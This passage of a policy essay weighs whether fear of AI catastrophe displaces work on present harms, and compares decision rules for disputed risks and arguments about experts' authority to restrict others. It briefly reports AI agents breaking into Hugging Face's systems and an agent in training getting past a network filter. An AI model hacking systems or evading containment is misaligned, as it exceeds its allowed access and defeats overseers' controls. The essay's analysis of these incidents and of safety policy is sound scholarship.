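These results make sense if journalists who report an extinction warning then look for someone to dispute it. But the method assumes that only general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely, and the analyst conceded that each piece of evidence was weak. The analyst was also sympathetic to AI safety and so had an interest in finding no displacement, but did report the fall in copyright searches.

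More searches for Bender may not mean more attention to what she studies. Prospect reports her complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which journalists ignore outside critics or treat them as mere sceptics. If producers invite a linguist only to deny that the world is ending, she gets airtime but uses it to discuss catastrophe instead of her own research.

The debate was much larger by autumn 2026, and critics again saw attention to catastrophe displacing present harms. In September, Lennard (2026) objected in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people who offer the public a choice between apocalypse and redemption are asking it to ignore data centres and war machines. Some politicians soon ranked their concerns openly. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman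 from Arizona, who said in November that Congress's "top priority" must be to rein in the leading laboratories, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. Congress can have only one top priority, so her remark is better evidence for displacement than anything in the search data. But it is one member's opinion, and the controls she wants on the laboratories could also reduce some present harms.

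The clearest case from 2023 is the AI safety summit the British government held that November. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects connected to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that countries and existing international bodies could handle bias and misinformation better. That is reasonable as long as those countries and bodies do address these problems.

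### Money

Defenders have a weaker case on the size of the budgets. Loi and colleagues put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety at $336 million. Crary adds that the Future of Life Institute received $650 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The Ford and MacArthur foundations are major funders of work on present harms. Between 2019 and 2023 their main grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and Gebru's institute came to about $6.8 million, roughly a fiftieth of Open Philanthropy's figure.

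That comparison makes the critics' case look stronger than it is, because it compares one funder's whole programme with the income of three small groups from two foundations. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Two years later a coalition of ten foundations, again including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, an initiative covering democracy, work, education and culture. Work on catastrophic risk probably still receives more money, but less than fifty times as much.

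A large gap shows displacement only if present-harm groups would have received more had nobody worried about catastrophe. In a statement for the Senate's discussions of AI, Okezue Bell claims they would have, writing that effective altruists' focus on existential risk "diverts support away from groups addressing algorithmic injustice". Ford Foundation grants to two such groups do not show this. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years, and in August 2023, just after the first wave of alarm about extinction, it gave $1.33 million for three, raising the yearly rate from about $114,000 to about $443,000. Ford also gave Gebru's institute a larger yearly grant that month. Foundations take months to approve grants, so these may reflect decisions made before the alarm, but they rule out a sudden collapse in Ford's support.

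Whether safety spending displaces work on present harms also depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. A donor who came to AI through effective altruism would more likely have paid for bednets than for an audit of hiring software. If so, the people who lose most from this spending are those at risk of malaria, whom critics of AI's present harms seldom mention when discussing it.

Inside a company the trade-off is more direct. Testers who spend a month checking whether a model could help someone make a pathogen cannot spend that month checking whether it manipulates lonely users. Loi and colleagues plausibly suspect that work on existential risk takes up much of the money for alignment research in this way. Companies could easily confirm or refute this by publishing how their safety teams divide their time.

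### Laws

If fear of catastrophe crowded out other legislation, recent laws should cover catastrophe and little else. They cover both kinds of harm.

| | Present harms | Catastrophic harms |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The AI Act (2024) bans social scoring and regulates AI in hiring, lending and policing | The same Act makes developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce systemic risks |
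| California | A 2025 law makes operators of companion chatbots respond when users express suicidal thoughts | Another 2025 law makes large developers publish their plans for risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage |
| New York | A 2025 law imposes similar duties on companion chatbots | The RAISE Act (2025) makes large developers maintain safety plans and report serious incidents |

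California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed his state's two laws within a few weeks of each other. A year earlier, he had vetoed a stricter bill on catastrophic risk just after signing 17 other AI bills, several of them on deepfakes. So when he did choose between the two kinds of law, he rejected the one about catastrophe. Congress also acted on a present harm in 2025 by making it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

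Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 is another example. It came several months after the first wave of alarm about extinction, and it dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that month that talk of hypothetical harms could divert legislators' attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, which removed both sets of protections. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI in 2024, then postponed it after businesses complained about the burden. In these two cases, the threat to rules on present harms came from people who wanted less AI regulation overall.

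None of this shows what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. They might have passed stronger laws on hiring or ignored AI entirely. An enacted law may also have little effect. The EU began to apply its duties on general-purpose models in August 2025 and left most of its duties on hiring and lending until later, although its ban on social scoring took effect before either.

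Crary goes further and says that people who fear rogue AI often try to block other kinds of regulation. Her evidence is a dismissive remark Hinton made in 2023 about Gebru's work, that racial justice and similar concerns are not "as existentially serious" as machines taking over. But Hinton was ranking two dangers, and people who consider one danger more serious do not usually try to stop others from addressing the lesser one.

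### Shared causes and remedies

A more ambitious reply to the displacement claim is that present harms can build up into a catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken institutions and make one another worse, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse from which humanity does not recover.

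As a hypothetical example, suppose a society faces ten severe crises in a century and has a 1 per cent chance of failing to contain each. Its chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. If disinformation and distrust raise the chance of failure to 3 per cent per crisis, the chance of at least one failure rises to 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. Together, these harms more than double the chance of a failure, even though neither looks existential by itself. Most failures would still fall well short of extinction, so the existential risk would be much smaller than either total.

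Whittaker's favourite recent example fits Kasirzadeh's account well. She cites a CNN report that a chatbot used by American intelligence invented information about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear material, and that the United States prepared a military response. *Signal'ın direktörü Meredith Whittaker*, a Turkish version of her BBC interview, quotes her as saying that the two countries nearly went to war. She uses the story to argue that careless use matters more than superintelligence. If the report is accurate, it also shows that an ordinary software error could contribute to a war between nuclear powers, a risk that many people in AI safety would count among those they work on.

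In a related argument from AlgorithmWatch, Loi and colleagues describe a chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, countries then fail to cooperate, and nobody can deal with existential threats. They think longtermists neglect such chains because short, direct ones are easier to model, but acknowledge that showing this bias would take further research. Kasirzadeh's account has a similar gap, since nobody has measured how much a given amount of surveillance or disinformation raises the chance of collapse.

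Critics also have a good reason not to rely on this argument. A biased hiring program wrongs the people it rejects even if civilisation is safe. If their treatment matters only because it slightly raises the risk of extinction, they again come second to a hypothetical future.

Max Tegmark has proposed a remedy for both present harms and catastrophe. His Future of Life Institute published the 2023 letter, and Gebru and her co-authors accused it that year of ignoring present harms. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he began with chatbots that harm children and used them as his main example. He pointed out that a company must run a clinical trial before selling a pill that might make teenagers suicidal, but not before selling them an artificial girlfriend. He wanted binding safety standards for companies selling such chatbots and for anyone building superintelligence (transcript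 in Digital Watch's *Town Hall*, 2026).

Limits on what agents can access would also help both camps. Whittaker fears agents that can read everything on a phone, and the agents in July broke into computers. An engineer who gives an agent only the permissions it needs for its task protects Signal's users and makes another Hugging Face attack harder. Disclosing training data, as Gebru and her co-authors want, could likewise help both researchers looking for stolen work and those looking for dangerous knowledge in a model.

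But some remedies for one harm worsen another. If governments let only a few approved companies hold the most powerful models, they may reduce the risk of misuse, but they also concentrate power, which is one of the harms in DAIR's statement. Whittaker told the Davos audience that treating such questions as "ethical" makes them an afterthought, like painting "smiley faces on the side of the bomber". She thinks the first question is who owns the data and computing power. A company could pass all of Tegmark's safety tests and still own most of both.

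### Who sets the agenda

Critics can accept the survey results and the list of laws and still argue that displacement happens earlier, when a few officials decide what an institution is for. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed the public, who do not choose the subjects of Senate hearings. Loi and colleagues give the example of Max Katz, whom an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy, including a series of forums in 2023 and 2024.

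This establishes access, and the senators' published recommendations are a rough check on its effect. In their May 2024 roadmap, they mentioned bias, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risk, and left most of the details to committees. Their most specific recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year of public money on AI research and innovation outside defence. If anything displaced attention to the people AI already harms, it was more likely enthusiasm for the technology than fear of catastrophe.

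Britain offers a stronger example. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on what ministers considered the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This is plainly displacement, though no opinion survey would have detected it. The institute kept some present harms on its list, among them fraud and images of child sexual abuse. The government was also trying to stay close to a Trump administration that disliked talk of bias, so longtermism may have had little to do with the decision. But officials found it easy to drop bias from an institute set up mainly to study catastrophe.

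## Decision rules when the probabilities are disputed

Ministers who rank bias below biological weapons are comparing a harm researchers have measured with one whose probability is disputed. An expected-value calculation needs that probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a usable figure. Governments still have to decide, because leaving AI alone is also a decision. People have proposed at least four rules for such cases: precaution, permissionless innovation, resilience and conditional commitment. None of them removes the disagreement, but some turn it into a question the two sides are more likely to settle.

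### Precaution

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Governments endorsed this form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, and hardly anyone objects to it. The strong form requires regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk.

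In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the principle leads "in no direction at all". Regulation has risks too, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating. Suppose a new model might help someone make a pathogen but might also help researchers find an antibiotic. Releasing it risks an epidemic, withholding it risks deaths from infections the antibiotic would have cured, and nobody can prove that either choice is safe. *The Paralyzing Principle*, a shorter version of Sunstein's argument published by the Cato Institute, adds that the strong form isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage.

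One possible fix is to apply the precautionary principle only to catastrophes. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a version that would require phasing out or significantly restricting any activity that could lead to a catastrophe by "a scientifically plausible mechanism". But a ban can also lead to catastrophe by a plausible mechanism, for instance by pushing AI development into secret military programmes, so the principle would rule out the ban too.

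The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule in 2006 that does give an answer. People should compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, provided that:

- they have no reliable probabilities;
- they care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could turn out in ways they cannot accept;
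- the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Gardiner's condition about gains is hard to meet for AI. A healthy thirty-year-old may be content with life as it is, but someone with motor neurone disease cares a lot about a treatment that AI might find. They could agree about the danger and still disagree about whether Gardiner's rule applies.

Gardiner's rule also requires the threat to be realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster reports that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to agree on this condition, which excludes far-fetched fantasies. Since July 2026 an attack by AI agents has plainly been realistic. Whether extinction is realistic is less clear, and a sceptic such as Kaplan would say that the rule doesn't apply to it. Calling a scenario realistic is itself a rough judgement of probability, so the rule doesn't avoid the dispute over probabilities. It does make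 the dispute easier to settle, because people can agree on a yes or no more readily than they can choose between 0.38 and 5 per cent.

*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single formula can probably capture what people mean by being careful, and that a few practices from navigation capture it better. A captain in fog, for example, slows down, sounds the horn and posts a lookout without first calculating the chance of a collision.

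### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defends nearly the opposite rule: developers may build and release AI without asking permission, and the authorities step in when someone has shown that it does harm. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) compares this to treating a new technology as innocent until proven guilty. According to the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he makes an exception for "a concrete, near-term threat".

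The courtroom comparison is weak. Courts presume that defendants are innocent because punishing an innocent person is a grave wrong. Nobody owes a new aircraft the same presumption, and airlines seem able to operate even though their aircraft must be proven safe. A better argument for the rule is that people learn from trial and error. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that when experiments cost more, people try fewer of them and miss chances to reduce existing dangers. If a regulator had demanded proof that self-driving cars were safe before allowing any on the road, their makers could never have collected the evidence, and human drivers would have kept causing fatal crashes.

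A society can learn from an error only if it survives and can still correct it. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, proposes letting innovation go ahead and intervening "only in a post hoc or restitutionary manner". Restitution works when an AI product misdiagnoses a patient, because a court can make the company compensate the patient and fix the product. It is little use after a pandemic, and no court can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied.

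This objection is strongest when the possible disaster is extinction. With smaller disasters, both going ahead and delaying can cause irreversible losses, because a patient who dies waiting for a treatment can't be compensated either. Most delays differ in that a government can end them the next year if they prove to be a mistake.

Advocates of permissionless innovation also tend to exaggerate what the other side wants. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer describes precaution as the "mother, may I" approach. Rosner and Bakir, in *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, complain that some American and British policymakers equate precaution with Luddism. A law that makes a company test a model's hacking skills before release is hardly Luddism. The attack on Hugging Face was a demonstrated harm with a named victim, so anyone who follows Thierer's own rule consistently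 should now accept some restrictions on how companies test agents that can hack.

### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society as people gradually reorganised their work around them. They want governments to prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. They also want governments to avoid concentrating power, and to avoid restricting freedom on grounds that people can reasonably reject.

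Narayanan and Kapoor define "speculative" more carefully than most critics do. They call a risk speculative if its true level might be zero and further research could establish whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement will reveal whether one is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment as speculative, like the asteroid. Under their definition, there is good reason to study a speculative risk, whereas ITIF uses the word to dismiss risks.

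Narayanan and Kapoor think three kinds of measure will help whatever happens: protecting institutions such as the free press, building up research and technical expertise in government, and setting up practical defences such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They also want to promote competition, open-weight models and a variety of regulators. They admit that this second group could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they advise governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

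The advice to encourage open-weight models is the weakest part of the case for resilience. A government that follows it may discover its mistake only after people have copied the models, when it can no longer change course. Whether to take that chance depends on how likely a dangerous superintelligence is, although resilience was supposed to let governments decide without estimating that probability.

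They are more convincing about the drawbacks of nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI. If thousands of applications rely on one approved model, a flaw in that model exposes them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A government that has relied on keeping a model secret is also badly prepared if someone steals it.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about jobs but not what they say about danger. He thinks AI differs from earlier inventions because it develops abilities that even its makers did not foresee, which could justify extraordinary government action. They replied in May 2026 with the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* In their view, an intervention is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, the more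 it:

- acts on anticipated harms instead of demonstrated ones;
- burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- bypasses the normal process of making law.

After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have criminalised putting any bomb-making information on the internet. The government also investigated a programmer under arms-export law for releasing encryption software, which later made online banking possible. Both cases are fair warnings about overreach, though neither bomb-making information nor encryption software could act by itself.

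Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless concede that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They don't rely on restriction mainly because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They also admit that resilience needs competent legislation, funding and coordination, which the US government is bad at. This is a serious difficulty, because thousands of hospitals and utilities would have to improve their security, and many won't, whereas a restriction has to bind only a few companies. But a hospital that neglects its security endangers far fewer people than a stolen model does.

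Some people who reject Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI still accept much of their policy. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as merely a new tool, but argues that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. Jackson (2026) argues for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by RAND, which critics of effective altruism regard as part of the movement's network. If people with such different expectations want the same defences, those defences are probably worth having in most futures.

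In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research group in November that will work on resilience, which they say "must become central". They expect AI to keep improving quickly. To give society early warning, they plan to test whether AI can automate AI research, though a warning is useful only if somebody knows how to respond to it.

### Conditional commitments

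Under a conditional commitment, a developer agrees in advance that if a specified test shows that a model has a specified dangerous ability, the developer will stop training the model or hold back its release until specified safeguards are in place. Karnofsky promoted such promises in 2024 under the name "if-then commitments".

The great advantage of promising to pause if a test shows danger is that the parties do not have to agree on how likely the danger is. Suppose a pause would cost $10 billion. Someone who sees a 1 per cent chance that the test will trigger it expects the promise to cost $100 million, which is cheap insurance against being wrong. Someone who sees a 50 per cent chance expects it to cost $5 billion, but also thinks the pause will probably be needed. Both can sign, provided they agree on what result would show danger and have a test that a dangerous model would not pass.

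In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a sensible reason for this change, since a rival close behind would soon create the same danger. But Anthropic could have foreseen that just as easily in 2023, and a promise to pause provides little protection if it lapses when keeping it would hurt the company.

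Reaching the highest level of OpenAI's framework led to more safeguards for its new model, Astra, but only a short interruption. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that in August the company could not rule out that the model had reached this "critical" level, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stronger controls. OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and began releasing the model two days later, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

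Other pauses followed incidents. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter, the company said it would pause training and other tool-using work on its most capable models. So AI companies will stop work when something has visibly gone wrong, which is much closer to Thierer's rule than to a conditional commitment. A law that also bound Anthropic's competitors could remove its reason for retreating.

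### One model under all four rules

Suppose a company has trained a model that finds unknown flaws in software and writes programs to exploit them. Hospitals could use it to repair their systems before criminals use it to shut down the hospitals. The numbers here are invented, but suppose everyone accepts them. Hospitals and utilities have 10,000 such flaws and could repair 1,000 a month with the model's help. A rival will publish an equally good open-weight model in three months. Nobody knows how likely a catastrophic attack is, but everyone agrees on the worst case for each choice.

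| The company's choice | Deaths in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Publish the model's weights today | 50,000 |
| Sell monitored access to anyone today | 20,000 |
| Give defenders access for three months, then sell it to anyone | 5,000 |
| Never release it | 15,000 |

Never releasing the model is worse than giving it to defenders first, because the rival's model would arrive before anyone had repaired anything.

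| Rule | What the company may do | Whose costs count |
|---|---|---|
| Strong precaution | None of the four, since each could kill people | Everyone's, without any way to compare them |
| Gardiner's precaution | Give defenders access first | Those of the people who die in the worst case |
| Permissionless innovation | Release it today, unless its hacking skill is a concrete, near-term threat | Those of the developer and of users who would have to wait; those of victims once someone has harmed them |
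| Resilience | Give defenders a short head start, then release it widely while the government pays for repairs | Those of attack victims, of small organisations that need the tool, and of the public if a few companies gain too much power |
| Conditional commitment | Whatever it promised before the test, such as defenders only if the model breaks into five of twenty practice networks | Those that its authors considered when they chose the threshold |

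Gardiner's rule favours giving defenders the model before the public rather than suppressing it, although critics of precaution often assume that caution means a ban. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* includes a quotation approving of this "differential access". Aiming for resilience leads to much the same choice for different reasons.

The example also shows why restriction and resilience work better together. A three-month head start lets defenders repair 3,000 of the 10,000 flaws before attackers get the model. If public money triples the rate of repair, they can repair 9,000. With the money but no head start, attackers get the model while all 10,000 flaws are open.

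In practice the facts would be less clear. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus points out that Chinese open-weight models helped Hugging Face limit the July attack, and that attackers could strip the safeguards from similar models. He finds the net effect of open models hard to assess, and wants AI companies to slow down or pause.

Even people who accept every number in the example can disagree about what to do. One may regard a break-in on a practice network as a concrete threat, while another may want to see a real victim before restricting anyone. More data will not settle this, because they disagree about who should bear the burden while the risk is uncertain.

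People may also disagree about responsibility. Suppose giving approved defenders a model first would prevent 400 deaths from attacks, but 500 patients would die because clinics too small to be approved could not protect themselves. Someone who only adds up deaths would release the model to everyone, while someone who thinks a company must never arm attackers would restrict it even though more people would die. Kapoor and Narayanan also appeal to responsibility, but they oppose the restriction, since it falls on clinics that have attacked nobody.

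Finally, somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. In this example the company decides, and a clinic it leaves off the list of approved hospitals has nobody to appeal to. People who trust the company will see the list as a sensible precaution, while those who fear concentrated power may prefer a somewhat higher risk of attack to letting one company decide which hospitals may protect themselves.

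## Whether special knowledge gives a right to restrict others

A clinic owner left off a company's access list might believe everything the company says about the danger and still ask who put it in charge. In a September 2026 essay for The Free Press, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, asks this about the whole field of AI safety. He warns readers that effective altruists are "trying to restrict your access to the most important technology of the 21st century". He adds that the only thing the movement's overlapping institutions agree on about the future is that the reader should not control it.

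### Sankar's argument in premises

Sankar's comparison with Lenin is an argument as well as an insult. In a post on X that Yáñez-Richards translated into Spanish for the news agency EFE, he argues that the old vanguard and the new one both use an elaborate theory to reach the same political conclusion, that an enlightened few must restrict everybody else for their own good. Lenin did think something like this. In *What Is to Be Done?* (1902), he wrote that workers left to themselves would get no further than trade unionism, so socialist theory had to reach them from outside.

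The argument has five premises, and only the last is a moral claim.

| Premise | Kind | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates of AI safety claim to know humanity's probable future better than others do | Factual | True of many, who publish probabilities of extinction |
| They do not really know it | Factual | Disputed, though nobody has a well-founded probability |
| They conclude that they must restrict others for those people's own good | Factual | Half true: they want restrictions, but mainly to protect third parties |
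| They are gaining the power to do so | Factual | True inside some companies, much less so in legislatures |
| Knowing more does not give anyone a right to restrict others | Moral | Depends on what makes authority legitimate |

In public Sankar relies mostly on the second premise. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) quotes him telling Fox News that effective altruism is a "doomsday cult" whose prophecies have "no rooting in a technical reality". This is the wrong premise to rely on, because the forecasters' technical competence is irrelevant if knowledge gives nobody a right to rule. If competence does matter, Sankar is asking Americans to trust his technical judgement over that of the researchers he criticises.

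People well outside Sankar's political camp also support the fifth premise. Liberal Currents' *Elon Musk's Artificial God* criticizes effective altruism for casting rich technology workers and executives as a "revolutionary class", uniquely suited to judge what the world needed.

### What makes an expert the boss

The philosopher David Estlund coined the word "epistocracy" for rule by those who know more. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he divides the case for it into three claims: that political questions have better and worse answers, that some people know those answers better than others do, and that their knowledge entitles them to rule. Estlund is willing to grant the first two but rejects the third. "You might be correct," he tells the would-be ruler, "but what makes you boss?" He thinks people may use political power over others only if they can justify it to people of every reasonable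 point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the wise are.

The history of thalidomide illustrates the difference between expertise and authority. In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), received an application to sell the drug. She kept asking for better evidence of its safety while the manufacturer pressed her to approve it. Thalidomide, already on sale in Europe, harmed more than 10,000 babies. Kelsey's knowledge of drugs explains why she was right to hesitate, but she could keep thalidomide off the American market only because Congress had given her agency that power in 1938. A professor with the same knowledge could have objected publicly but had no power to block the drug.

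Estlund also suspects that any group chosen for its knowledge may share biases that nobody has yet identified. AI safety is open to this suspicion. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers who feared extinction built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. When opponents of the AI race marched on Anthropic's office in March 2026, at most a couple of hundred people came, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that most were men and nearly all were white. One demonstration is weak evidence about the makeup of a whole field. But Estlund's objection is rather easy to make and hard to answer, because it does not require anyone to show what the bias is.

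Joseph Raz's theory gives more weight to expertise. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that someone normally has authority over people who would act better on the reasons they already have by following that person's directives than by relying on their own judgement. Patients have good reason to avoid harmful drugs, and most will do so more reliably by following a drug regulator than by reading the trials. Authority therefore varies from person to person, and Raz says that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. By the same reasoning, an AI safety rule might bind the maker of a dating app but not Yann LeCun, who knows as much about neural networks as any regulator.

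However, LeCun's expertise would not exempt him from a rule meant to coordinate laboratories. Suppose five laboratories would each like all five to spend three more months on safety tests, but none will do it alone because the others would overtake it. Even if every laboratory's chief scientist knew more than the regulator, a binding rule would help them do what they already have reason to do. The government's authority here comes from its power to bind all five at once. Safety advocates lack that power, however good their forecasts are, so Raz's theory supports a legislature's authority much better than theirs.

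Raz's theory still depends on the disputed probabilities, though. Whether people would do better by obeying depends on the facts, whatever they believe. If the danger is imaginary, a rule meant to prevent it only stops people from doing things they had good reason to do. Sankar could therefore accept Raz's theory and still oppose the rule.

### For their own good, or for other people's

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over an unwilling adult only to prevent harm to others. This principle supports Sankar when an AI restriction is for the good of the person restricted, as when a company stops its chatbot from explaining to an adult how to fast for a week. Most proposals about catastrophic risk are more like withholding instructions for making a pathogen, which protects the people the user might infect, so Sankar's phrase describes these proposals badly.

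Mill still wanted limits on regulators. He thought governments were much more likely to abuse the power to prevent crimes than the power to punish them, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. His example was poison, which can be used to kill rats or to commit murder. He opposed making every buyer get a doctor's certificate, which would be expensive for honest buyers and sometimes impossible. He preferred that shops record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the purpose. The closest equivalent for AI is a rule that companies must check and record who uses a model's most dangerous abilities. Such a rule would deter people who fear being caught, but it would do little to stop someone willing to die in an epidemic he had started, and nothing to stop an agent that acts without a user's instructions.

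Mill allowed society to act against a "definite risk" of damage as well as against damage itself. Hacking by AI agents is a definite risk, but extinction may not be, so someone who follows Mill could support strict rules on testing agents and still oppose a ban on superintelligence.

Drug licensing is harder to defend than limits on dangerous AI by Mill's standard, which allows restricting people only to prevent harm to others. A dying patient who takes an untested drug mostly risks his own life, yet the law stops companies from selling it to him except under special arrangements. Anyone who calls AI safety rules a Leninist imposition should therefore object more strongly to the FDA, but most Americans who dislike waiting for drugs do not see licensing as a seizure of power by pharmacologists.

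Nuclear power is a closer comparison because a meltdown harms neighbours who never agreed to the risk, and critics often cite it as a warning. In *The Resurgent Doomers*, Erickson answers the journalist Kara Swisher's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons by pointing to Three Mile Island and the 100 nuclear plants that America never built. Doing without nuclear plants can lead to deaths. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany closed many of its reactors and burned more coal. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

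But the German reactors were closed by an elected government with broad public support, not by a vanguard, and many energy experts disagreed with the decision. If Jarvis and his colleagues are right, it was both legitimate and a deadly mistake. Erickson's history is a good reason to doubt that restrictions on AI will be wise, but not to think that the people who ask for them are taking power they have no right to.

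### How much surveillance a ban might need

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that a law can come from an elected government and still create powers that nobody should have. He was responding to proposals to license the most advanced models. Howard regards a model as a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, which nobody can make safe for every use. He would regulate what people do with AI and leave them free to develop it. If governments license development, he argues, a few companies and officials will have the full models while everyone else gets a limited version, and the gap in power will grow. He coined "dislightenment" because he thinks this would reverse the Enlightenment's gains in spreading knowledge and power.

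Howard is right that licences concentrate power, but his preferred rule, like permissionless innovation, is weak when misuse does irreparable damage. The rule also assumes that a person misuses the tool, but no person did in the attack on Hugging Face.

Haldar takes the objection further in *AI doomers will doom us*, arguing that to enforce a limit on training, a government would have to monitor every chip factory and look for secret factories and suspicious uses of electricity. Haldar expects the agency that does this to later declare other technologies too dangerous to allow.

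This is speculative, but Nick Bostrom has described a version of the same system in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the hardest paper for safety advocates to explain away. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that almost inevitably destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from glass, metal and a battery, so that the few people who wanted to destroy a city could do so.

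If one person in ten million would use such a weapon, the world contains about 800 of them. To have even a 50% chance of stopping them all, the police could have no more than about a 1-in-1,150 chance of missing each one. Ordinary policing falls far short of this. Bostrom therefore considers a "high-tech panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious.

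Bostrom does not recommend building it, and he gave the tag an Orwellian name, the "freedom tag", to remind readers that a despot could use it. But he argues that a sufficiently vulnerable world would need very effective preventive policing and global governance, and he suggests that governments might develop the ability in advance so they could turn it on quickly. Critics are right to find this alarming, because a government with the power to watch everyone could itself bring about the permanent tyranny that longtermists count among existential catastrophes.

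Present proposals for AI would require far less surveillance than the panopticon, because training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres that only a few companies own. Regulators could inspect those companies without watching everyone else. How long this will last is uncertain. Suppose that today's most dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train, and that better methods cut the number needed by two-thirds every year. After five years someone could train the same model with about 400 chips, and after ten years with two. A permanent ban would then require something much closer to Haldar's police state, whereas a pause of a year or two would not. Advocates of a permanent ban should explain how they would enforce it once training takes so few chips.

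### Asking elected governments to decide

The most direct reply to Sankar is that advocates mostly ask governments to act. *the left should start taking ai capabilities seriously* quotes the July letter in which 1,300 laboratory employees ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, without asking to run anything themselves. Two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a separate bill on frontier AI. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* treats these bills as part of an influence campaign, noting that Anthropic had given money to both men. Even so, legislators decide whether a bill passes.

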